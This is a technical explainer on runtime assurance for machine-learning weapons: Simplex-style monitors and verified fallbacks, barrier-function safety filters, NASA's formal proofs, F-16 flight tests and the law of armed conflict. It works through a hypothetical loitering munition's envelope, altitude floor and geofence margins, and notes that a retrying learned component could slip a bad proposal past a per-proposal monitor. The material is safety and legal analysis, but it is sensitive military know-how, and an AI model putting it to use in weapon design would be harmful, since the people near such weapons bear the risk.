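# Runtime assurance and verified fallbacks for weapons that use machine learning

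## What is runtime assurance, and which parts of a weapon could it govern?

Runtime assurance is a design method in which a component that nobody can fully verify controls a machine. A simpler, verified component monitors the machine as it runs and overrides the first component before the machine breaks a stated limit. The idea comes from control engineering. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998 and in which a plain, dependable controller protects a more capable one. Interest has grown with the spread of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

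Such networks can fly a weapon or recognise its targets. If nobody can certify the network, engineers might still certify limits on what it does. How much of the weapon's behaviour those limits can cover depends on which limits engineers can state exactly and a monitor can check in flight.

### Why a neural network is hard to certify

Makers of aircraft software mostly follow a standard called DO-178C. The developer writes requirements, traces each one to the code that implements it, and tests the result. The developer must also show that the program does nothing beyond those requirements, which Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes as showing that there are "no surprises".

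The tracing step fails for a neural network because nobody can match an individual weight to a requirement. The network's code is a generic routine for multiplying and adding, and its behaviour comes from its weights, a long list of numbers set during training. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a study, backed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that found the link from requirements to implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

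Neural networks are also difficult to test. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, because untested code may hide an unintended function. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100 percent coverage. Finer measures take into account how strongly neurons respond, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, cite earlier experiments in which higher neuron coverage did not reliably expose more faults.

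The number of possible inputs also limits testing. A grey image of only 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10^9864 forms, too many for any set of tests to certify correct behaviour across all of them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason researchers turned to formal verification, mathematical proof that covers every input in a given range. One early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

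Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem in a special case. For collision avoidance, a large table computed from a mathematical model already contains the right answers, and the network only compresses it. They compared the network with the table at every point of a grid and stored the mismatches separately. Their best networks matched at least 97 percent of the table, and the stored exceptions made the combined system right at every grid point. No such table exists for a network that recognises armoured vehicles, because nobody can list the correct answer for every image a camera might take.

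Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, the European civil aviation regulator, will at first accept no machine learning at the two highest design assurance levels, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The joint European and American standard for airborne machine learning, ED-324, will cover only lower levels in its first release, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. None of this binds military authorities, but anyone who has to approve a weapon that uses machine learning faces the same technical difficulty.

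### Bounding what the network can cause

The alternative is to leave the network unverified and limit the effects it can have. The main published standard for this is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). ASTM, an international standards body, wrote it with drones in mind and presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which means collecting evidence before the aircraft flies that each part is sound.

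Four terms describe the arrangement:

- The *learned component* is the part whose behaviour comes from training. ASTM uses a wider term, "complex function", for anything that has not gone through accepted aerospace design practice, including parts bought off the shelf.
- The *monitor* is the verified part that decides whether the learned component may keep acting.
- The *fallback* is the action or controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. ASTM's name for it is the "recovery function".
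- The *envelope* is the set of states and actions that the monitor permits.

ASTM distinguishes two boundaries. The outer one, the "predefined bounds", marks the limits of safety, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. The monitor acts when the vehicle reaches a second threshold, which designers derive from the first and set far enough inside it to give the fallback time and room to work. ASTM also requires an assured "input manager", which checks sensor data for consistency before the monitor may rely on it.

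*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that an alarm must come with a backup and a condition for switching to it. It also describes a variant, the safety filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as needed and leaves the learned component running. It warns that a filter can fail along with the component it checks if both rely on the same corrupted camera stream.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard's second edition, a monitor needs the same assurance level as the function it bounds. They add that at every point where the learned component may operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, designers must build it or forbid operation there.

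The safety argument attaches to the monitor, so developers can retrain or replace the learned component without starting the argument again. This matters when new versions appear faster than any authority can certify them. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which this holds. The learned component must have no other path to the controls, the fallback needs its own certificate, and the monitor's approval must be sound for the whole set of actions it would allow. A low error rate on individual proposals is not enough. Suppose a monitor tests proposals one by one and wrongly passes 5 percent of the bad ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n bad proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40 percent after ten and 92 percent after fifty. A component that simply tries again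 after each refusal will eventually get a bad proposal past such a monitor, even if it was not designed to defeat it.

Cofer has a more basic doubt about whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They could in his own demonstration, where a network guided an aircraft's steering by estimating from camera images how far the aircraft had strayed from the centre line of a runway or taxiway. His team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. Monitors slowed or halted the aircraft before it left the pavement. This worked because satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional image processing could each estimate the same distance without the network.

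### Moving, choosing a target, releasing force

Definitions of autonomous weapons cover choosing a target and releasing force, but not movement, such as flying. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes the US Defense Department's wording as typical: a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. A UN expert group settled on similar wording for lethal systems in 2026. Such a definition does not require machine learning, and Lundgren and Wood note that it includes missile interceptors and even landmines. For runtime assurance, it helps to treat movement as a third function, because the three need very different limits.

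One example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to strike and then dives into it. It carries one warhead, and its learned recogniser spends up to 40 minutes searching a 4 km by 4 km box for armoured vehicles. The box contains a hospital on the military's no-strike list of protected places, and roads with civilian traffic. The recogniser stopped learning before the weapon entered service. Lundgren and Wood think a system able to rewrite itself in use almost certainly could not go through the testing a lawful weapon needs.

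| Function | Possible limits on the munition | What the monitor must know |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Stay inside the box; end the search after 40 minutes | Its own position and speed, and the time |
| Choosing a target | Attack only armoured vehicles, and nothing within a set distance of the hospital | Where the object is, and what it is |
| Releasing force | Arm the warhead only inside the box, within the 40 minutes, and with any approval that the rules demand | Position, time, and whether a valid approval exists |

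Most published work on runtime assurance concerns movement. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier research as focused mainly on the safety of the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. ASTM's worked examples include automatic ground avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines a flight controller with two automatic monitors and a human safety pilot as a backup to them. One monitor handles only flight quantities such as speed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The other handles collision avoidance and a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross. The collision rule is d − ρ ≥ 0, where d is the distance to be kept and ρ is its smallest safe value. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026)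 describes flying an experimental F-16 with a related method.

Runtime assurance suits a weapon's movement because the limits on movement can be defined by position, speed and time. Instruments measure all three, and the laws of motion predict position and speed over the next few seconds.

A limit on which target the weapon may choose is also partly geometric. If the munition can fix a vehicle's coordinates, a monitor can compare them with the hospital's. Checking that the target is an "armoured vehicle" is harder. Cofer's monitors had other ways to measure where the aircraft was, but no second instrument measures what an object is. To catch the recogniser mistaking a bus for an armoured carrier, the monitor would have to recognise vehicles itself, and a verified program that did this well would leave little need for the learned one. Cruder checks are still possible, such as using a measured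 length of four metres to rule out a tank, though a length of seven would not rule out a lorry.

Some proposals do not address this difficulty. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) lists switching rules for lethal autonomous weapons, including one that blocks forbidden attacks and another that holds fire on a target who has surrendered. In one example, a missile in flight identifies its target as a toddler playing marbles, not a man planting a roadside bomb, and aborts. The rule is sensible, but it depends entirely on telling the toddler from the man, which is the judgement the monitor was supposed to check.

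Limits on releasing force look simpler, since most are conditions that software can confirm, such as the time, the place and whether there is a valid approval. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose writing rules of engagement as clauses that software evaluates before a system acts, with force available only after designated officers approve. They list empirical validation as an open question. An approval check also guarantees only that somebody approved, not that the officer had a true picture of the target.

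A loitering munition carries its warhead into the target, so its final dive is both a movement and the release of force. Limiting where the munition may fly therefore also limits where it can explode, although the blast may reach past the boundary. The same kind of limit does less for an aircraft that drops bombs, because a bomb keeps travelling after release.

### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict sets the same minimum for every weapon, whether or not it uses machine learning. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian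 harm low, and to call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. *Weapons review* comes earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires each state party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.

In the example, staff can enter the hospital's coordinates before launch, but not the positions of traffic during the search. If a bus pulls up beside an armoured vehicle 35 minutes into the search, the lawfulness of the strike depends on a comparison that nobody made beforehand.

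Legal reviewers first ask whether a weapon is banned. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a further stage, in which they consider whether the law restricts the weapon's use, or whether it needs special training or rules of engagement. They would assess a certified envelope at this stage, as a restriction on use that the maker has built into the weapon. Its value to them depends on how well it lets them anticipate what an attack will do. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but a Defense Department directive requires a legal review before an autonomous weapon enters service.

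No treaty sets specific rules for autonomous weapons, and none is close. A UN review conference on conventional weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but its legal status is not settled, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). For now, reviewers have to judge a weapon that uses machine learning, and its envelope, by the general rules.

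## How does a verified fallback take over from a learned controller?

A fallback is useful only if it takes over early enough. An aircraft diving steeply 50 metres above the ground may already be too low to pull up. Designers therefore work out the states from which the fallback can still keep the vehicle within all its limits, and the monitor transfers control before the vehicle leaves those states. Simplex is the best-known design of this kind. Its guarantee depends on a short proof and on several assumptions about the vehicle, its sensors and its computer.

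### From factory upgrades to flight control

Simplex began as a way to change software in systems that had to keep running. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described factories and defence systems that kept outdated computers because a faulty upgrade could halt production or cause an accident. The three worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and were already using the name Simplex in 1995, although Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper.

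The standard safeguard at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and follow the majority. Voting does not catch design errors, because every copy shares them. Voting also obstructs upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes the new version, and if they upgrade a majority, one bug in the new version makes the whole system fail.

Sha and colleagues instead paired two programs that may behave differently as long as both meet the safety requirements. They compare this to an airliner's oxygen masks and pressurised cabin, which work differently but both keep passengers alive. A trusted program, the "safety unit", handles the new software's communication with the rest of the system and can therefore shut that software out. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base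 keeps moving to correct it. Audience members rewrote the control software while it ran and inserted any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the method to a plasma process for making computer chips.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow, verified one and a fast, unverified one. A small verified checker lets the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or alter items, and then confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

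Steering a vehicle is harder, because a computer often cannot tell whether a command is correct. But it can calculate whether the vehicle would still be recoverable after carrying the command out. Simplex rejects any command that fails this test and gives the others what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt". He gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. For the older laws to serve as a backup, the normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the older laws can stabilise.

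### The switching rule and its proof

In Simplex, the *advanced controller* corresponds to the learned component, the *baseline controller* to the fallback, and the *decision module* to the monitor and its switch. The *plant* is the machine under control, such as an aircraft or a munition.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) distinguish two sets of states. The *allowed set* contains every state in which the vehicle is within its limits at that moment. The *recoverable set*, which they call the safe set, contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle within those limits. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the allowed set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable set because it cannot stop in time.

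If the vehicle is in the recoverable set R when the fallback takes control, it stays in R for as long as the fallback runs. Control engineers call this property *forward invariance*. R depends on the fallback, so better brakes give a larger R.

The monitor checks the vehicle at fixed intervals. At each check, it calculates every state the vehicle could reach before the next check, whatever commands the learned component sends. If all those states lie in R, the learned component keeps control until the next check. Otherwise, the fallback takes over at once.

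The proof that the vehicle never breaks a limit goes by induction:

1. The vehicle starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at some check. If the learned component keeps control, every state it could reach before the next check lies in R, so the vehicle stays in R. If the fallback takes over, the vehicle stays in R by forward invariance.
3. In both cases the vehicle is in R at the next check, where step 2 applies again. It therefore never leaves R, and since every state in R is an allowed state, it never breaks a limit.

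The argument does not depend on how the network chooses its commands. Its conclusion holds even if the network is badly trained or an enemy has altered it, provided the network meets Wan and colleagues' condition of having no other path to the controls.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a less cautious rule, in which the monitor simulates only the command the network has just proposed. This rule leaves the network in control more often but is sound only if the command stays fixed until the next check.

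### What the proof assumes

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid when the real vehicle deviates significantly from that model. Damage can cause such a deviation. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change a system's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design may no longer work. Designers can allow for gusts, wear and modelling errors by adding a disturbance of limited size to the model. The monitor must then count more states as reachable, so it takes over earlier. The guarantee still fails if a disturbance exceeds the limit.

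The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the vehicle's state. Hobbs and colleagues describe an automatic ground-avoidance system whose navigation unit fails. Without extra checks on the data, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Zheng and colleagues write that a monitor cannot check every verified property in flight, because some depend on conditions that no sensor measures and others take too long to compute.

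Each check covers only the interval up to the next one, so if a check comes late, the vehicle may already have left R. The learned component could itself cause the delay by occupying the processor, so Sha and colleagues suggested giving the safety unit higher priority. The code of the monitor, switch and fallback must also match the design, and Sha requires proof that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt that code.

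The vehicle must also start in R. A munition released too low and too fast has no guarantee from the outset.

The proof covers only the limits designers used to define the allowed set. Hobbs and colleagues describe an architecture with separate monitors and fallbacks for different dangers, which handles the most critical danger first. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the system might steer it away from the ground but let it cross the geofence. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

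### A worked example: an altitude floor

Suppose that the loitering munition described earlier must stay above a fixed altitude while it searches. (It has to break this floor in its final dive, so the limit cannot apply during an attack.) It is descending at 60 m/s, and the fallback is a pull-up that gives a net upward acceleration of 20 m/s². The pull-up takes three seconds to stop the descent. With v for the rate of descent and a for the upward acceleration, the height lost is:

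v² / (2a) = 60² / (2 × 20) = 90 m

At this rate of descent, the munition is in the recoverable set only if it is at least 90 m above the floor. Phan and colleagues use the same formula for the braking distance of a ground rover.

The monitor has to act earlier than that, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds. If the learned component can accelerate the munition downwards at up to 10 m/s², then by the next check the munition could have dropped another 6.05 m and be descending at 61 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 61²/40, or about 93 m. The monitor must switch to the fallback at any check where the munition is less than about 99 m above the floor. If the altimeter can read up to 5 m too high, the threshold rises to about 104 m.

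The margin depends heavily on the figures. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others as they are.

| Change | Height above the floor at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| None | 104 m |
| The measured rate of descent may be 2 m/s too low | 110 m |
| The munition needs half a second to roll upright before it can pull up | 135 m |
| The pull-up gives 15 m/s², not 20 | 135 m |
| The monitor checks once a second | 193 m |
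| The munition is descending at 120 m/s | 383 m |

Speed has the largest effect because the height lost grows with the square of the speed. Checking less often also increases the height lost by a lot, since the munition keeps falling, and may keep accelerating, between checks.

The example also shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose the designers assumed a deceleration of 20 m/s² and set the threshold at 104 m, but wing damage limits the munition to 15 m/s². Stopping from 60 m/s then takes 120 m. Even with an exact altimeter, the munition would drop about 16 m below the floor, although the monitor worked as designed.

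### Computing the recoverable set

When the only variables are one altitude and one speed, a formula is enough to find the recoverable set. An aircraft has many more variables, including its attitude and rates of rotation, so finding the recoverable set becomes the hard part of the design.

One method uses a *Lyapunov function*, a kind of mathematical energy that falls whenever the fallback is in control. If the energy starts below some level, it stays below it, so all the states under that level form a set that the vehicle cannot leave. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring whose position x₁ and speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. They use the function

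V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

Under the fallback, V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The states where V is at most 1 form an ellipse inside the allowed square, so a monitor can use the ellipse as its recoverable set. Checking whether a state is in it takes one line of arithmetic. But the ellipse covers only about 69 percent of the square, and some states outside it are also recoverable, so the monitor will sometimes intervene unnecessarily. Finding a suitable function is also hard, and the methods for doing so do not generally scale to complex vehicles.

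*Reachability analysis* calculates all the states a vehicle could reach, given uncertainty about its position and the disturbances it may meet. Engineers can do this before or during the flight. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) reports such a calculation for seven simulated robots with 28 variables in total, which took about two milliseconds on a laptop. The robots obeyed simple linear equations, and the researchers considered the method intractable for large nonlinear systems such as a group of aircraft.

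A monitor can also test only the vehicle's current state instead of describing the whole set. It simulates the fallback from that state and checks that the vehicle stays within every limit until it reaches a *backup set*, a small set of states that designers already know to be safe indefinitely. The simulation can stop there. For a car, the backup set might be standing still in a safe place, and for a fixed-wing aircraft it might be circling in clear air.

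Hobbs and colleagues explain that online simulation suits complex vehicles and changing surroundings because the monitor can use new data without recomputing the set. However, prediction errors grow with the length of the simulated flight. A single simulation also does not account for uncertainty, and it checks only separate moments, so the vehicle could break a limit between them. Designers can shorten the simulation by computing a larger backup set before the flight.

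Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another, but safety filters, including those based on control barrier functions, rely on similar sets.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan during flight

In the original architecture, engineers must prove before the flight that the fallback works throughout the recoverable set. For nonlinear vehicles there is no direct way to build such a fallback. Mehmood and colleagues remove the requirement by having the monitor check individual plans as the vehicle moves. At each step:

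1. The learned component proposes a command.
2. An unverified planner extends the command into a complete escape plan, a sequence that begins with the proposed command and ends with one that the vehicle can repeat forever.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If it keeps every limit indefinitely, the monitor stores it in place of the old plan.
4. The vehicle carries out the first command of the stored plan.

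If the monitor rejects the new plan, or runs out of time to check it, the vehicle continues with the plan from an earlier step. The proof is again by induction. The vehicle starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the vehicle always has a safe plan to follow, even if the learned component and the planner are both wrong at every step.

Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor could reject every new plan. They therefore prove a second theorem, that the learned component's commands always go through if each command leaves the vehicle recoverable, the planner always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real planners will not always find a safe plan when one exists, so some unnecessary interventions are likely.

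In their first case study, simulated robots start evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10 and drive to the opposite side. They must stay at least 1.7 units apart. The researchers deliberately weakened the route-planning software. With seven robots, the planner proposed crossing paths at the eleventh step, so the monitor rejected them and kept to the stored plan. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten plans. All twelve still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

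The second study uses a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. Like the networks Christensen and colleagues studied, the planner's collision-avoidance networks compress a table. They were designed mainly for two aircraft, and the researchers adapted them to larger groups. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet (about 457 m).

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
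|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks alone kept four aircraft safe but sent them on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their direct routes. With fifteen aircraft, the traffic formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

These results show that two unreliable components can make a safe system when a monitor checks their plans against an accurate model. In the F-16 study the model was exact, because the monitor used the same equations that moved the simulated aircraft. A clearance of half a foot above the required distance would provide little assurance in real flight. Computing time also limits the method. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose a new command every two seconds. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in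 turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each aircraft in those two seconds.

With this method, certifiers no longer have to verify the fallback, but they depend more on the monitor, its model of the vehicle and the speed of its computer, so the method does not reduce the total trust a system needs. They also need an initial safe plan, which in the F-16 study was for every aircraft to circle clockwise forever.

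### Neural Simplex: handing control back

Early versions of Simplex left the fallback in charge until someone re-enabled the advanced controller by hand, which is a serious drawback for a vehicle that has to finish a mission. Phan and colleagues, whose advanced controller is a neural network, add a rule for returning control to the network and retrain it while the fallback is in charge.

The rule for returning control to the network has to be stricter than the rule for taking it away. Otherwise the two controllers could alternate rapidly near the boundary. One version simulates the network several steps ahead and returns control only if the network would not trigger another takeover. A simpler version waits until the vehicle is well away from the boundary. In a test with a simulated rover, the fallback took over when the rover was at full speed and an obstacle could be within 0.41 m after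 the next step. It returned control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away.

While the fallback drives the rover, the network keeps producing commands, which are not carried out. The system simulates each command and penalises the network for any that would have left the rover unrecoverable. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points, and the fallback took over in 456 runs. They then ran the original and retrained networks, without a fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs that would have triggered a takeover from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training helped much less, even with about forty times as many updates.

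They also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback can only switch off the pump, because the device cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The monitor must therefore predict an overdose in time to prevent it.

The way developers train a network can affect how often it needs the fallback. Phan and colleagues trained some networks to balance an inverted pendulum while a filter replaced each unrecoverable command with a recoverable one, and they used only the replacements for training. In testing, these networks produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. Networks that had been penalized for their own unrecoverable commands produced none. A likely reason is that the filter kept the first group's bad commands out of their training. Developers who train a munition's controller behind a filter could therefore end up with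 one that constantly needs the fallback.

Retraining the network does not weaken the proof, but a weapon that retrained itself in use would be open to Lundgren and Wood's objection about testing. Developers can avoid the objection by retraining the network in simulation and freezing it before they submit the weapon for review. The rule for returning control works equally well with a frozen network.

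### What NASA has proved about the switch

The inductive proof is short enough to check by hand, but applying it to a moving vehicle with periodic checks leaves room for mistakes. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA have therefore written the argument in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, they model the system as a *hybrid program*, which combines the discrete steps of software with the continuous motion of a vehicle.

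Their general theorem involves three conditions. S is the safety property, such as keeping a minimum distance. M is the condition that the monitor checks, and the fallback takes over when M is false. G is a condition that must hold at the handover so that the fallback can do its job. The theorem guarantees that S always holds if the user can prove the following:

- At the start, S holds, and so does either M or G.
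- While the monitored learned component runs from any safe state, S continues to hold, and G holds whenever M does not.
- From any state where G holds, the fallback can run for as long as it likes without breaking S.

The theorem holds even if the learned component is a black box and there is a delay between checks, up to a maximum that the user sets. A related theorem covers systems that return control to the learned component.

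The user still has to design the fallback, choose M and G, and prove the three statements from the equations of motion, because these depend on the vehicle. Proving the second statement requires some bound on what the black box can do. In the drone examples, Slagel and colleagues assume limits on its speed.

The proofs can reveal requirements that a designer might miss. In one example, a drone follows another and must not get too close. During verification, Slagel and colleagues discovered that the proof worked only if the time between checks was no longer than the follower needs to brake from its maximum speed to its minimum. In another example, a drone dodges sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft. The time between checks must then be shorter than the drone needs to move sideways by the required separation.

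In their third example, a fixed-wing drone must stay inside a circular airspace. The learned component may fly it within an inner circle. When the drone leaves that circle, the fallback turns it towards the centre and flies it straight back. The surrounding ring must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can cover between checks plus twice its turning radius. For a drone flying at 60 m/s with a turning radius of 200 m and checks every 0.1 seconds, the minimum width is 406 m. The model ignores height, and its equations of motion include no wind.

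Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system. A computer has checked the logic of the switch and its application to three simplified drones. Anyone applying the theorem to a real munition would still have to show that its airframe, sensors and flight software behave as the model describes.

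## What have safety filters and overrides shown in flight?

The Simplex proof and NASA's theorem hold for any vehicle that behaves as its model describes. Flight tests show how well such designs work on a real aircraft, with imperfect sensors, a rough model and somebody pushing against the limits. Much of the public evidence comes from two systems on the F-16 fighter: a ground-collision override in service since 2014 and an experimental safety filter that flew in September 2024. Both supervised human pilots. The published tests with autonomous software are smaller and cover collisions and boundaries, not weapons.

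### Control barrier functions

Safety filters adjust a command instead of switching controllers. Many rely on a *control barrier function*, a function h of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For an altitude floor, h could be based on the height above the floor.

To stop h from becoming negative, the filter limits how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

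The designer chooses α, a positive number. The rule lets h fall quickly when the vehicle is far from the limit and h is large, more slowly as the vehicle gets closer, and not at all at the limit. A vehicle that starts with h = h₀ and always obeys the rule still has h ≥ h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it can approach the limit but never cross it.

The filter receives the command that the pilot or the learned component wants, u_des, and passes on the command u that solves this problem:

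minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

If the desired command u_des obeys the rule, the filter sends it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the nearest command that obeys the rule. For many vehicles the rule is a linear inequality in the command u, so finding the nearest command is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

Suppose the loitering munition is flying at 60 m/s straight at the edge of its box. Let h be its distance from the edge and α be 0.2 per second. The rule caps the closing speed at 0.2h, so it has no effect until the munition is 300 m away. At 150 m the cap is 30 m/s. The munition would probably stall at that speed, so it has to turn until its path makes an angle of no more than 30 degrees with the edge. At 50 m, the angle can be no more than about 10 degrees.

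This example ignores the munition's physical limits. At 300 m the rule would require it to start turning faster than any aircraft can, so the optimisation would have no solution. Designers need an h that accounts for the vehicle's limited ability to turn, climb and brake. Finding one is hard, and is much the same problem as finding the recoverable set.

### The filter on the X-62A VISTA

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, by Andrew Singletary and three co-authors, describes a way round this problem. Its filter, Guardrails, flew on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. Guardrails calculates h during the flight by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. Turning takes the aircraft away from a geofence, and staying level keeps it between the altitude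 limits. The value of h is the simulated aircraft's smallest margin at any point in the manoeuvre. If h is positive, the real aircraft can still make the turn without crossing the geofence or an altitude limit.

An ordinary barrier filter would also have to calculate how each possible command changes h, which becomes expensive for a model with as many variables as an aircraft needs. Guardrails skips that step and mixes two commands:

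k = (1 − λ)k_desired + λk_backup, where λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

The pilot's command is k_desired, and k_backup is the command that would start the backup turn. λ is close to 0 far from every limit, so the pilot flies normally. It reaches 1 at the boundary of the recoverable set, where the backup turn takes over completely. The designer chooses β, which determines how early the filter begins to act. If β is 0.2 and h is measured in seconds, for instance, the backup command has a weight of 1 percent when h is 23, 10 percent when h is 11.5 and 50 percent when h is 3.5.

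Suppose the pilot asks to roll towards the geofence at 40 degrees per second while the backup manoeuvre would roll away at 10. When λ is 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the fence, at 15 degrees per second. It starts to roll away only when λ passes 0.8. The filter starts changing the pilot's inputs before it has to, so the mixture is usually not the safe command nearest to the pilot's request. In exchange, the pilot feels a gradual loss of control rather than a sudden one.

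The team proves that the mixture keeps the aircraft in the recoverable set if the model is exact and the filter acts continuously. Their simple model treats the aircraft as a point mass with eight variables and two commands, roll rate and load factor (the force on the aircraft and pilot as a multiple of gravity). It leaves out wind and assumes that the nose always points in the direction of flight. Guardrails does not control airspeed.

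The team completed 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. Pilots tried to break the limits.

| Limit | What the pilot tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled back hard on the stick | The measured load passed the limits by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 ft | Pushed up through the ceiling, then down through the floor | The aircraft stayed inside but bobbed up and down near the limits |
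| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the fence |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor together | Attacked the limits repeatedly, for ten minutes in one test | The fence and floor held, with slight load-factor overshoots |

The three limits in the last row can conflict. In one test the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it parallel to the fence. A level turn at that angle needs 3.9 g, just under the permitted 4 g. A slightly steeper bank would have made it impossible to respect both the altitude floor and the load limit.

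*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports a success rate of 100 percent, counting the load-factor overshoots as passes. The overshoots happened because Guardrails capped the load factor it requested, not the load factor the aircraft reached, and the real control surfaces respond in a more complicated way than the model allows. A certifier would treat the overshoots as a broken limit, even though a fraction of a g does not harm a pilot and designers could remove the overshoot by setting the cap lower.

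Wind could produce a larger error. A munition flying straight towards a fence at 60 m/s, with a turning radius of 200 m, comes 200 m closer before its turn takes it away again. In a 15 m/s wind blowing towards the fence, it comes about 285 m closer. A filter that does not model wind would start the turn about 85 m too late, unless it had a margin for such errors.

Some tests also caused a rapid loss of speed, which Guardrails did not protect against. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

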